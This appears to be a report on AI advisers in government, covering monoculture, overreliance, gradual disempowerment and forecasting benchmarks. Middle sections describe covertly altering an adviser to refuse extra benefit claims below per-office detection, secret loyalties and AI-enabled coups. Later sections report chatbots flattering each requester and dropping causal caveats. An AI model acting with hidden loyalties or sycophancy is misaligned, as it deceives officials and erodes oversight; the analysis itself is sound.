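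The effect is usually small in their examples. In one, the firms lose about 4% of the value they could have had, and in another, with three firms, each gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. A large enough gain in accuracy outweighs the effect. If the system in the table put the best candidate first 62% of the time, both agencies would do better with it than with their own panels. Under another standard model of ranking, sharing a list makes no difference.

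Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that when each firm chooses the source of advice that suits it best, the total value of the people hired is at least half the highest total that any combination of sources could produce. This holds for any number of firms and sources, provided that no candidate has a negative value and every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one.

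The proof starts with the people the firms would hire under the best combination of sources. If, under the firms' actual choices, rivals who move earlier take at least half of these people, measured by value, the actual total already includes that half. Otherwise, more than half would still be available, and the firms could get at least that much value by switching to the sources they would use in the best combination. Since no firm gains by switching, they must already be getting at least that much.

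A factor of two still allows a loss of half the possible value, which would be a disaster for a health service. The limit also grows when sources are systematically biased, and there is no limit if the bias is unrestricted. Even so, this result and the small losses in the 2021 examples make hiring a weak case against shared advisers. Hiring is also unusual among government decisions, because a person hired by one agency is no longer available to the others. Grants from a fixed budget and council tenancies work the same way, but most benefit claims do not.

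### Which objections to monoculture survive

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, examine three objections to using one algorithm for all decisions of the same kind. They mostly consider hiring, and conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose.

The best-known objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, a person it ranks badly may never find work. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without a job depends on the number of jobs. If two firms share a random ranking of three candidates, a given candidate comes last, and so misses out, in two of the six possible orders. If the firms use separate random rankings, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, which is also one in three.

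This reply works only if there is a fixed number of places. As Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge, it would not work for film awards, because every jury can give its prize to the same actor. Benefits are closer to awards in this respect, because an office that wrongly refuses one eligible family does not have to accept another. A shared mistake can therefore exclude more people.

Appeals can correct fewer errors when the tribunal relies on the same AI system as the office it reviews. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 5% of valid claims, every refused claimant appeals, and a tribunal working independently misses 5% of the wrong refusals. Only 0.25% of valid claims then end in refusal. If the tribunal relies on the same system as the office for the same point of law, the figure may be as high as 5%.

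A tribunal that buys a different AI system may still fail the same claimants if both systems learned from the same records. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how often several models all fail on the same person. Some failures come from random choices made during training, and training the model again on the same data can avoid them. Others occur because the data include nobody like that person. If one claimant in 1,000 has some unusual circumstance, a random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of including no such claimant, and every model trained on that sample may refuse claimants with that circumstance. With 5,000 records, the chance is below 1%.

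Another objection to monoculture is that applicants cannot improve their chances by trying elsewhere and have only one system to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that repeated attempts favour people with time and money, and that a score averaged from several algorithms is harder to game. The first answer is even stronger for public services than for hiring, since nobody's right to a benefit should depend on finding a lenient office. Gaming is still a concern in fraud detection, because a fraudster who discovers which wording gets past one office's screening system can use it in every office that has the same system.

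The remaining objection is that many separate judgments contain more information than one. Hedden and Raghavan tested this by simulating firms hiring from a pool of 1,000 people. Firms with separate estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms with one shared estimate. A single system that averaged all the separate estimates did slightly better still. A government could therefore, in principle, use one system without losing the information in separate estimates, but someone would have to keep producing those estimates, which may defeat the purpose of buying one system.

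Hedden and Raghavan find a related point about experimentation more convincing. In their model, 1,000 people choose one after another between two options with unknown success rates, and each picks the option with the better record so far. If everyone sees the same record, early bad luck can lead everyone to abandon the better option permanently. Groups that keep separate records discover the better option more often, and Hedden and Raghavan proved that this holds over any long enough period.

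A shared adviser could have this effect on job centres. Suppose a care course is better than a welding course, but the adviser recommends welding because the first few care trainees happened not to find work. If every job centre follows the recommendation, nobody will learn that the care course is better. Firms are partly protected from this because they cannot all hire the same person and so have to try others, whereas job centres can all choose the same course. The objection is therefore stronger for public policy than for hiring, though a department could meet much of it by assigning some trainees to the two courses at random.

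Despite these drawbacks, there is a case for using one system, which is consistency. If 100 offices interpret a rule separately and five get it wrong, whether a family receives its money depends on where it lives. With one system, people in the same position get the same answer, and a single correction fixes the error in every office. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when all outcomes come from one ranking. The argument for consistency is strong for settled rules, such as an age limit, where differences between officials are mistakes. It is weaker where officials do not yet know what works, because comparing the results of their different decisions may be the only way to find out.

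### Who decides when the official signs

Shared errors would matter less if officials could always fall back on their own judgment. Whether they can depends partly on whether they have real authority as well as formal authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Real authority tends to belong to whoever has the information.

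In their model, a superior and a subordinate both look for a good project. The superior finds out enough to choose with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks her own favourite, which is worth *B* to her. If she is uninformed and the subordinate is informed, she approves his recommendation, which coincides with her favourite with probability *α*. Her expected benefit, before the cost of her own research, is

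*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

The superior signs every decision, but the subordinate has real authority when he is informed and she is not, which happens in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases. If the superior is informed in 60% of cases and the subordinate in 50%, he has real authority in 20%. If she is informed in only 10% and he in 95%, his share is about 86%.

The model also explains why the superior might stop informing herself. Her benefit rises with *E* at a rate of (1 − *eα*)*B*. With *e* = 0.5 and *α* = 0.8, this rate is 0.6*B*. If the subordinate is very well informed and nearly always wants what she wants, so that *e* and *α* are both 0.95, it is less than 0.1*B*. Extra research then brings her about a sixth as much benefit, and she may sensibly spend the time on something else.

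An AI adviser can take the subordinate's place in this calculation, even though it has no preferences of its own. Here *α* is the chance that its recommendation is the one the official would have chosen with full information. An official who overestimates *α* will do too little research and approve too many recommendations. One of Aghion and Tirole's arguments for deference does not apply to AI, because overruling a chatbot does not discourage it. They argue that a boss can gain by being too busy to interfere, since a subordinate who keeps being overruled may stop looking for good projects.

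In Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can start doing research again whenever she likes. A real official may find this harder after years without practice, and a department may have dismissed the staff who once did the work. A department that cannot process claims without an AI system loses some authority over it, because it cannot credibly threaten to switch it off.

### When everyone stops checking

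Officials also learn from their colleagues how much checking is normal. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose whether to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer unchecked, or check it. They update their trust in the AI as they go. Checking an answer shows them how good it was, while accepting it unchecked gives them a vaguer and more favorable impression.

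When the simulated people only shared their experiences, their levels of trust converged but average overreliance hardly changed. Biswas also tested a version in which unchecked use became more attractive to people who saw their neighbours doing it. With a poor AI system and hard tasks, the share of choices in which people checked fell from 29% to 0.2% as this social influence rose from zero to its highest setting, and a measure of overreliance that gives more weight to worse errors rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The decline in checking was gradual, with no tipping point, so a real office might not notice it.

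Biswas then tried three remedies at a moderate level of social pull, where people checked in 4% of choices. Reducing the burden of checking by three-quarters raised this to 12%, weakening the social pull raised it to 17%, and making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%. This ranking depends partly on the chosen settings, because the pull of visible checking was more than three times as strong as the pull of unchecked use. With weaker settings, checking recovered only partially.

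The simulation shows that visible habits could cause a collapse in checking, but it does not estimate how likely a collapse is, because Biswas did not fit the model to data on real people. The simulated people never lose their ability to check and can resume checking at any time, which makes the model too optimistic about recovery. It may be too pessimistic in another respect, because the quality of the AI never changes and nobody is in charge, whereas a real office has managers who can require checks after a scandal.

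### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the idea of lost capacity to whole societies. They argue that governments serve people's interests partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Clerks and soldiers can also question or refuse unjust orders. If AI systems come to do most of this work, governments will depend less on their citizens. They point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to citizens because they need less from them.

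In this account, politicians might still pass the laws but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law says. Reviewing the systems' work might require other AI systems. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority would stay in parliament while real authority moved elsewhere. Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI system seeks power, because countries and companies that insist on slower human decisions may fall behind those that do not.

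Kulveit and colleagues expect the pressures to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying against limits. If the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they depend on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. The researchers conclude that people could permanently lose influence over their societies, which could even lead to human extinction.

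Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios treat technology as the driving force and people as bystanders, and include only feedback that makes matters worse. In real societies, people also organise, strike, vote for restrictions and refuse to use things, and their expectations can change the outcome before the technology arrives. Just as a bank can fail because its customers believe it will, fear of losing control to AI might produce a political conflict that stops or redirects the process.

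This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth or inevitable, but a weaker objection to the claim that resistance might fail. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and argue that the same economic pressures would weaken the institutions through which people might resist. Neither side can measure whether resistance or these pressures would prevail. Honest AI advisers could help by warning people that they were losing influence, but only if somebody asked, listened and still had the power to act.

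The narrower claim about advice is much less speculative. A parliament can come to depend on AI for drafting and interpreting laws without any change in who pays taxes or serves in the army. It can also end that dependence, as long as it keeps enough lawyers and clerks who can do the work without AI.

### Steering many decisions through one adviser

Someone could also use the adviser to get their way, a possibility that the discussion of lost capacity left out. A supplier can retrain a system, and a department can change the standing instructions that its staff never see. A government can order a supplier to alter its product, and an employee or intruder could hide an instruction in it. The US State Department's switch of models was public, but changes like these don't have to be made public.

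A hidden change to a system could be hard to detect from any single office. Suppose someone alters a system so that it recommends refusing an extra 2% of benefit claims, and officials follow the advice. Over a million claims, this adds 20,000 refusals. An office that handles 200 claims a month and normally refuses 40 would see about four more, which is within the usual monthly variation of around six either way. The change would be obvious in the national figures, because a total of 200,000 refusals would vary by only about 400 by chance. Only someone with access to the combined records could see it, and that person might be the one who ordered the change.

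A deliberate change can also affect only certain decisions. An adviser that is right about every benefit claim but favours one company in defence contracts would have an excellent track record. Ordinary accuracy tests would miss the problem unless they happened to include that company.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to seize a state. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategic planning, weapons development and hacking. Forethought's summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, identifies the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup, even in established democracies.

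"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three dangers. Leaders could replace staff, who might refuse an illegal order, with AI systems loyal only to those leaders. Somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone. A few people could also keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Secret loyalties bear most directly on advice, because an AI adviser that had them could gain the trust of many departments before anyone used it against them.

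Davidson and colleagues want developers to audit systems for secret loyalties and to give several parties access to their most advanced models. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Independence here means that different companies control the systems, not that their errors have a low correlation. One company's hidden instruction will then affect only its own system, even if the two systems err alike. A government that wants protection from both hidden instructions and shared errors has to check who controls the systems and how they err.

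There are several objections to the coup scenario. Plotters could not take over a country with AI advice alone, and as long as people command the police and the army, those people can refuse to cooperate. The scenario therefore depends on AI doing much more than advising. The plotters would also have to trust systems that they might not be able to control. Wider access to powerful models, which is meant to prevent a monopoly, could also give dangerous abilities to more people.

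These objections apply more to a coup than to quiet steering, which needs no soldiers and may even be legal. The same methods can also be used properly. An elected minister who changes the benefit rules is entitled to have every office's AI adviser reflect the change that day. Whether such an instruction is proper or abusive depends on whether the person giving it has the authority to do so, and whether others can see and challenge it.

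### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies publicly disagreed about how much people should let AI decide. According to a summary in Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, the news site Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees close to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to agree that people will hand authority to superintelligent AI. They thought people should do so safely instead of fighting to keep that authority. Critics told Axios that handing over authority would gradually erode human free will. Anthropic disputed the portrayal and said that it trains its Claude models to preserve human control.

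Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. In a post on X, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI to rule by autocrats, who have always promised faster and better decisions than democracies make. He doubted the promise, but argued that even if it were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency. He also accused his critics of confusing AI that governs a society, which he opposes, with AI that carries out a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

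Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had already written on 22 November that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" if people had to give up control over their future to get it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reported both remarks, along with Amodei's complaint that some chief executives call AI just a tool without making their products any different. All three men help run companies that compete for the same customers, so each has a commercial reason to sound like the safest supplier.

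On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), warned that AI might soon begin to improve itself without human direction.

The case for handing some decisions to AI rests on accuracy. The Straits Times recalled that Amodei had told The New York Times in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". If a doctor wrongly overrules a very accurate system, patients may die unnecessarily. The objections concern legitimacy and aims. Citizens can vote out a minister who closes the wrong clinic, but they can't vote out an AI system. Nor can accuracy, however high, settle whose journeys the clinic should shorten.

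Amodei's distinction between tasks and government reconciles the two positions for a car or a cancer drug, but it helps less with benefit claims. Deciding one claim looks like a task, because it involves establishing facts and applying a rule. But much of a welfare ministry's work is deciding a million claims the same way, so a system that recommends the answer to each can set policy even if no one gave it the right to govern.

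## Tests of AI systems: accuracy, stability and shared errors

A system that recommends decisions on a million claims can do a lot of harm if it is often wrong, or if its recommendations change with the wording of the question. Tests without a human user can reveal both problems, but the results go out of date quickly because developers replace their models every few months.

### Scoring a forecast

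Forecasting is a demanding test because nobody can look up the answer in advance. The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

If an adviser puts the chance that a hospital will run out of beds in January at 80% and the beds run out, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If they do not run out, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Researchers average the scores over many questions, and a lower average is better. Someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.25.

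Because the errors are squared, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster correctly believes an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while saying 50% gives 0.25 and saying 100% gives 0.30.

### AI forecasters and the best human forecasters

ForecastBench is a running test that compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and software generates the rest from data series such as economic statistics. In spring 2026 the superforecasters still led the best LLMs by 0.017 points on the Brier score, where lower is better, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. One of those LLMs, Grok 4.20, scored 0.102. The gap is about the difference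 between missing every outcome by 32 percentage points and missing by 29.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had expected AI systems to match superforecasters in November 2026. But in July its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* identified systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy was no longer statistically distinguishable from that of superforecasters.

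Cassi's system, the highest-ranked of them, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another LLM analyses their reasoning to produce the final figure. An official who types the same question into an ordinary chatbot as a single prompt will get a worse forecast, though perhaps not for long. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised systems.

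Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the claim of parity. It objected that the superforecasters had last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the AI systems were being compared with an old measure of their performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

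ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions, so a forecaster can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) calculated in August that 442 forecasters had scored worse than the price they received and that none had reliably beaten it. The superforecasters had not beaten it either. People and machines may therefore have reached parity on these questions partly because they were equally good at staying close to a sensible market price. A minister planning a domestic reform will rarely have such a price to start from.

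Tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoid the problem of the old baseline, because professionals and AI systems compete in the same season. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, according to Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest comparison between a team of ten professionals and a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well.

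| Tournament | Bot team's score per question against the professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots improved greatly between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The summer difference between the teams is small enough that chance could easily explain it (*p* = 0.935), but this does not prove that the teams are equal. In spring, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still ran from −4.9 to 2.4. The best individuals also still outperformed the best individual bots. People took the first four places and six of the first ten in the summer ranking, down from nine of the first ten in spring.

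A bot won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, on 5 September 2026, and other bots came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that the winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The article added that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and that the questions extended only about four months ahead.

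On short-range questions with a clear answer, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as human experts, and far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from the AI company FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Governments have begun to buy such services. Mantic, another AI forecasting company, has worked for the British government, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

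### What will happen if we do this?

Most of these results concern events that don't depend on what the official does. A minister more often needs a conditional forecast, such as how rents will change if housing benefit goes up. Astral Codex Ten reported that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts who spoke to the site expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions, but were waiting for a new benchmark to measure the gap.

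Even a perfect conditional forecast might not show the minister what effect the policy has. Governments may tend to raise housing benefit when rents are already climbing. A forecaster who knows this can correctly say that rents are likely to rise if the benefit goes up, even if the benefit causes none of the increase. The forecast would get a good Brier score, but the minister could still wrongly conclude from it that raising the benefit pushes up rents.

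The long-range forecasts that many policies depend on are also largely untested. A forecaster at Mantic told Hindustan Times that he thought human judgment was still better for forecasts years ahead, but competent AI forecasters have not existed long enough for anyone to check.

### Caveats that disappear

A good adviser would warn a minister not to mistake a correlation for a causal effect. LLMs can distinguish the two well, but whether they mention the difference depends heavily on what the user asks for.

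In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four models six short business cases in which a statistic seemed to show that generative AI had improved a company's work. In one, companies that adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs on average, but they may have differed from other companies in size and industry. Every case had a flaw like this, so none of the statistics could establish an effect.

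Okumura presented each case in two ways. The academic prompt was to examine the data in terms of causal relationships. The practical prompt was to recommend, in a form suitable for a meeting, what management should do. Ten trials of each combination produced 480 answers. Another LLM scored them from 0, for treating the correlation as an effect, to 3, for explaining what evidence was missing. An answer counted as cautious if it scored at least 2, which required naming a specific alternative explanation.

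In a second experiment, Okumura repeated the practical prompts and followed each answer with one sentence asking the model to reconsider its judgment "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious after the academic prompt | Cautious after the practical prompt | Cautious after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
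| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

When the prompts were practical, almost all the answers that still expressed caution came from a single case, in which the user asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five prompts, the user assumed some course of action, for instance by asking how to present a proposal. Only one of the 200 answers to those prompts still expressed caution.

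The experiment exaggerates the contrast because the academic prompt practically told the models to look for causal problems. The cases also came from business rather than government, and the LLM that scored the answers, Claude Opus 4.7, was one of the four under test. Okumura scored 50 of Claude's practical answers by hand without seeing the automatic scores and agreed with 90% of them, but did not repeat this for the other models. The scoring could also count a sensible answer as lacking caution, for example if it recommended a small trial without explaining why.

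None of this explains a drop from nearly every answer to almost none. An official who asks for a recommendation to take to a meeting is likely to get one without the most important warning, even though the same model could have given it.

### When the wording changes the answer

Officials usually know which minister wants the answer and which organisation made the argument, and they may put both in the prompt. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems in Germany and Switzerland, wrote prompts of the sort it expected officials to use. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* gives two examples of what can happen when a prompt includes such details.

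In one test, a policy analyst asked an AI system for replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and one from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both offices asked what the "evidence most strongly supports". The system told Esken's office that the case for strong regulation was better supported, and told Merz's office that the case against sweeping regulation was better supported. It expressed medium confidence in both replies.

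AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but the emails differed in more than the name. Esken's office wrote that it favoured strong regulation, Merz's office wrote that it worried about the costs, and the analyst had asked the chatbot to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. The chatbot may have been sycophantic, telling each office what it wanted to hear regardless of who signed the email. The result is bad either way, because the evidence was the same for both emails.

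The other example was an argument for keeping nuclear power as a climate measure. A chatbot rated its strength at 0.78 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to KOF, an economic research institute at ETH Zurich. It rated the same words at 0.58 when the prompt attributed them to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power, because it treated such an argument from the foundation as implausible. Many people would instead conclude that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

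AlgorithmWatch selected these examples to show what can happen, and they do not measure how often it happens. In other cases a similar change made no difference, or the chatbot pointed out that the user was asking it to support a particular view.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026), by Michele Loi, who co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch article, gives a rough idea of how often a name changes a rating. It describes 26 runs with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o between December 2025 and January 2026, most of which presented a policy argument under a series of different names. The rating stayed the same in eight runs. In the others, the direction of the change varied. An argument for keeping Germany's limit on public borrowing fell from 0.65 to 0.58 under the name of a foundation that usually favours more public spending. An argument for loosening the limit rose from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of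 Christian Lindner, a politician known for defending the limit. In the Lindner case, the model did reason that an opponent's change of mind made the argument more credible.

These runs were exploratory, and the names usually came up one after another in a single conversation, so an earlier rating could have influenced a later one. Loi then ran a larger test, registering the design in advance and making a separate request for each rating. The test collected 2,976 ratings from five chat models and one specialised evaluation system. The clearest result came from GPT-6 Sol.

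| Argument | Rating under CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Rating under College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Of the two arguments attributed to CODEPINK, GPT-6 Sol marked down only the one about national security. This suggests that the model was reacting to a mismatch between the argument and its supposed author rather than marking down everything from the group. Loi measured this effect by how much the gap between two sources' ratings changed from one text to another. For each of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the change exceeded 0.05 in at least one German and one Swiss comparison. For the much older GPT-4o, it stayed below 0.05 throughout, so newer models are not necessarily steadier. Loi mostly chose pairs of sources expected to disagree, so ordinary briefings may produce smaller effects.

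Loi thinks an AI adviser should sometimes consider the source of a claim. If an official cannot check a claim about reactor costs, it matters whether an engineer or a lobbyist made it. But if a chatbot lowers its score for an argument's logic because it doubts that the named organisation would make that argument, the official sees only one number and cannot tell which judgment produced it. The official could ask about the argument first, without naming the source, and about the source afterwards. However, AlgorithmWatch found that official guidance and training often recommend adding context, such as the name of the minister who will read the answer.

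### Sound arguments with wrong details

Some errors would remain after any rewording because the model lacks the knowledge. Lucau and Voicu looked for these by giving six models 15 law proposals from the Romanian parliament. For each proposal, the models wrote a memorandum explaining why the law was needed, and an LLM scored it against the official one from 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-chat and GPT-5-mini, all released in 2025, averaged 4.6. Three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.8 and 4.0.

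The models did best on laws that amended procedures or put EU directives into effect (4.5), where the reasons follow a familiar pattern. They did worst on proposals that arose from particular domestic politics, such as one to set aside money for a single religious institution (3.9). This is consistent with Hayek's argument about local knowledge. The models still wrote plausible explanations for these proposals, with no sign in the text that the explanations were guesses.

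Claude Haiku 4.5 scored higher for including the right arguments (4.5) than for getting the facts right (4.1). Some of its memoranda contained invented article numbers or wrong dates. An official could discover a wrong article number in a minute by looking it up, but has little reason to do so when the memorandum is well argued.

Fifteen laws are a small sample, and the scores are less informative than they look. The LLM that marked the memoranda never gave less than 3 and tended to give longer texts higher marks. A memorandum also gives the official reasons for a law, which may not be the real ones. A high score shows that a model can write what a ministry would have written, but it doesn't help a legislator judge whether the law is wise.

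### Do different systems make the same mistakes?

The stronger and weaker models in the Romanian test mostly had trouble with the same laws. If this is generally true, an official gains little by asking a second chatbot.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how much the errors of AI models overlap, using 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus whose outcomes were known. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave a probability for every question. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) from each probability to get a signed error, then correlated the errors of each pair of models. The correlations were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

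The three models count as about 1.2 unrelated advisers under the effective-number formula (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2). Three people with correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 would count as 1.9 to 2.5. All three models also overstated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so an official who averaged their answers would still overstate it by 11.

A second chatbot would be a poor check on the first if the models' answers on benefit rules were similarly correlated. If two systems each err on 15% of yes/no questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.77, the second repeats about 80% of the first one's mistakes.

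There are good reasons not to apply the figure so directly. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and many newer systems search for information before they answer. The questions had also been settled already, between 2019 and 2025, so the outcomes might have been in the models' training data. Spiro flagged 27% of the questions as likely cases, but removing them left the average correlation almost unchanged, at 0.78.

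Spiro's definition of an error also counts surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen. Two forecasters who both say 50% before every toss of a fair coin will have an error correlation of 1, because each toss surprises them equally, yet neither has made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 correlation must come from such shared surprises. Chance cannot explain all of it, however, because Metaculus's human forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, while the models scored between 0.161 and 0.183. People evidently foresaw much of what surprised the models, though they could follow the news and the models had only the question and its background.

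Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Spiro compared the human forecast from before the launch with the first one recorded after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the LLMs' later answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for the shift towards the truth, Spiro detected no separate influence from the LLMs (*p* = 0.36).

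This is only weak evidence that there was no influence. The study had just a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Its forecasters were also unusually skilled, and many were studied only a few months after the launch, when few can have been in the habit of asking a chatbot. An official with a heavy caseload and no forecasting record might be much easier to influence.

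More recent models can fail in the same way, whatever the correlation between their errors. In four of Okumura's six cases, none of the 160 answers to the practical prompts kept its caution, although the models came from three competing companies. Someone who took the same request to another company's model would have found only agreement, and sending the short follow-up to the original model would have helped far more.

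Combining systems may still help if someone chooses them well. Cassi's forecaster uses several models, and Hindustan Times reported that some of the best systems combine LLMs from different companies. But a large group of AI advisers can do worse than a few good ones. In the summer 2026 tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.1 against the professionals, while the ten best scored −0.26. Weak bots probably explain much of that difference, so the result is weak evidence about shared errors.

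### From a good answer to a good decision

The value of a forecast depends on the decision it informs, but a Brier score doesn't take that decision into account. If extra winter beds cost £2 million and would prevent a £5 million loss in a severe flu season, they are worth buying whenever the chance of such a season is above 40%. When the best estimate is 55% and an adviser says 70%, the minister still rightly buys the beds. An adviser who says 38% when the best estimate is 42% makes a much smaller error, but it leads the minister to wrongly decide against buying them.

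Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, suggests that using forecasts may now be harder than producing them. A minister may ignore a good forecast, or keep asking for new ones until one suits the policy. Researchers who test a model alone also write every prompt themselves. Okumura's follow-up prompt restored most of the missing caveats because Okumura sent it after every practical answer, but an official in a hurry may not think to send it.

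## Experiments on whether AI advice improves decisions

Many researchers have now run experiments in which a person reads an AI system's answer and then decides. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary that combines 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. AI agents did most of the work, including searching for experiments, reading the papers and extracting the numbers, and they repeat the process as new papers appear. The October 2026 run found augmentation without synergy, meaning that on average people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone.

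### What the average effect means

Some experiments measure accuracy, others speed or the quality of a text. To compare them, Vaccaro and colleagues used a measure called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*,

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of the two groups, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a correction, slightly below 1, for small samples. Suppose officials working alone average 60 marks out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A *g* of 0.53 means that officials with AI average about 65. If the marks follow a bell curve, a typical official with AI then does better than about 70% of officials without it.

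| Comparison | Number of results | *g* in 2026 | 95% confidence interval | *g* in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone (augmentation) | 1,955 | 0.53 | 0.45 to 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Person with AI against the better of the two alone (synergy) | 171 | −0.35 | −0.52 to −0.18 | −0.23 |

The last column comes from the same three researchers' 2024 analysis of 370 results, in which most of the systems were older and non-generative. Hardly any experiments appear in both analyses, so the pattern does not depend on one generation of AI.

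The synergy figure is less certain than the augmentation figure. It comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone, and those who did may have chosen tasks that AI does well. The comparison is also strict, because it sets the team against whichever of the human or the AI did better alone. An office may not know in advance which that will be, and part of the lead may have been luck. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight outlying experiments, the loss shrank to −0.20.

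The results also vary widely. About 93% of the variation reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular office, and some teams may well have achieved synergy. People gained more when the AI alone outperformed them, which happened mostly in decision tasks. They also gained more when they and the AI handled different parts of a task, and when the AI explained its answer. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments in which people and AI divided the work may also have differed from the others in their tasks or AI systems.

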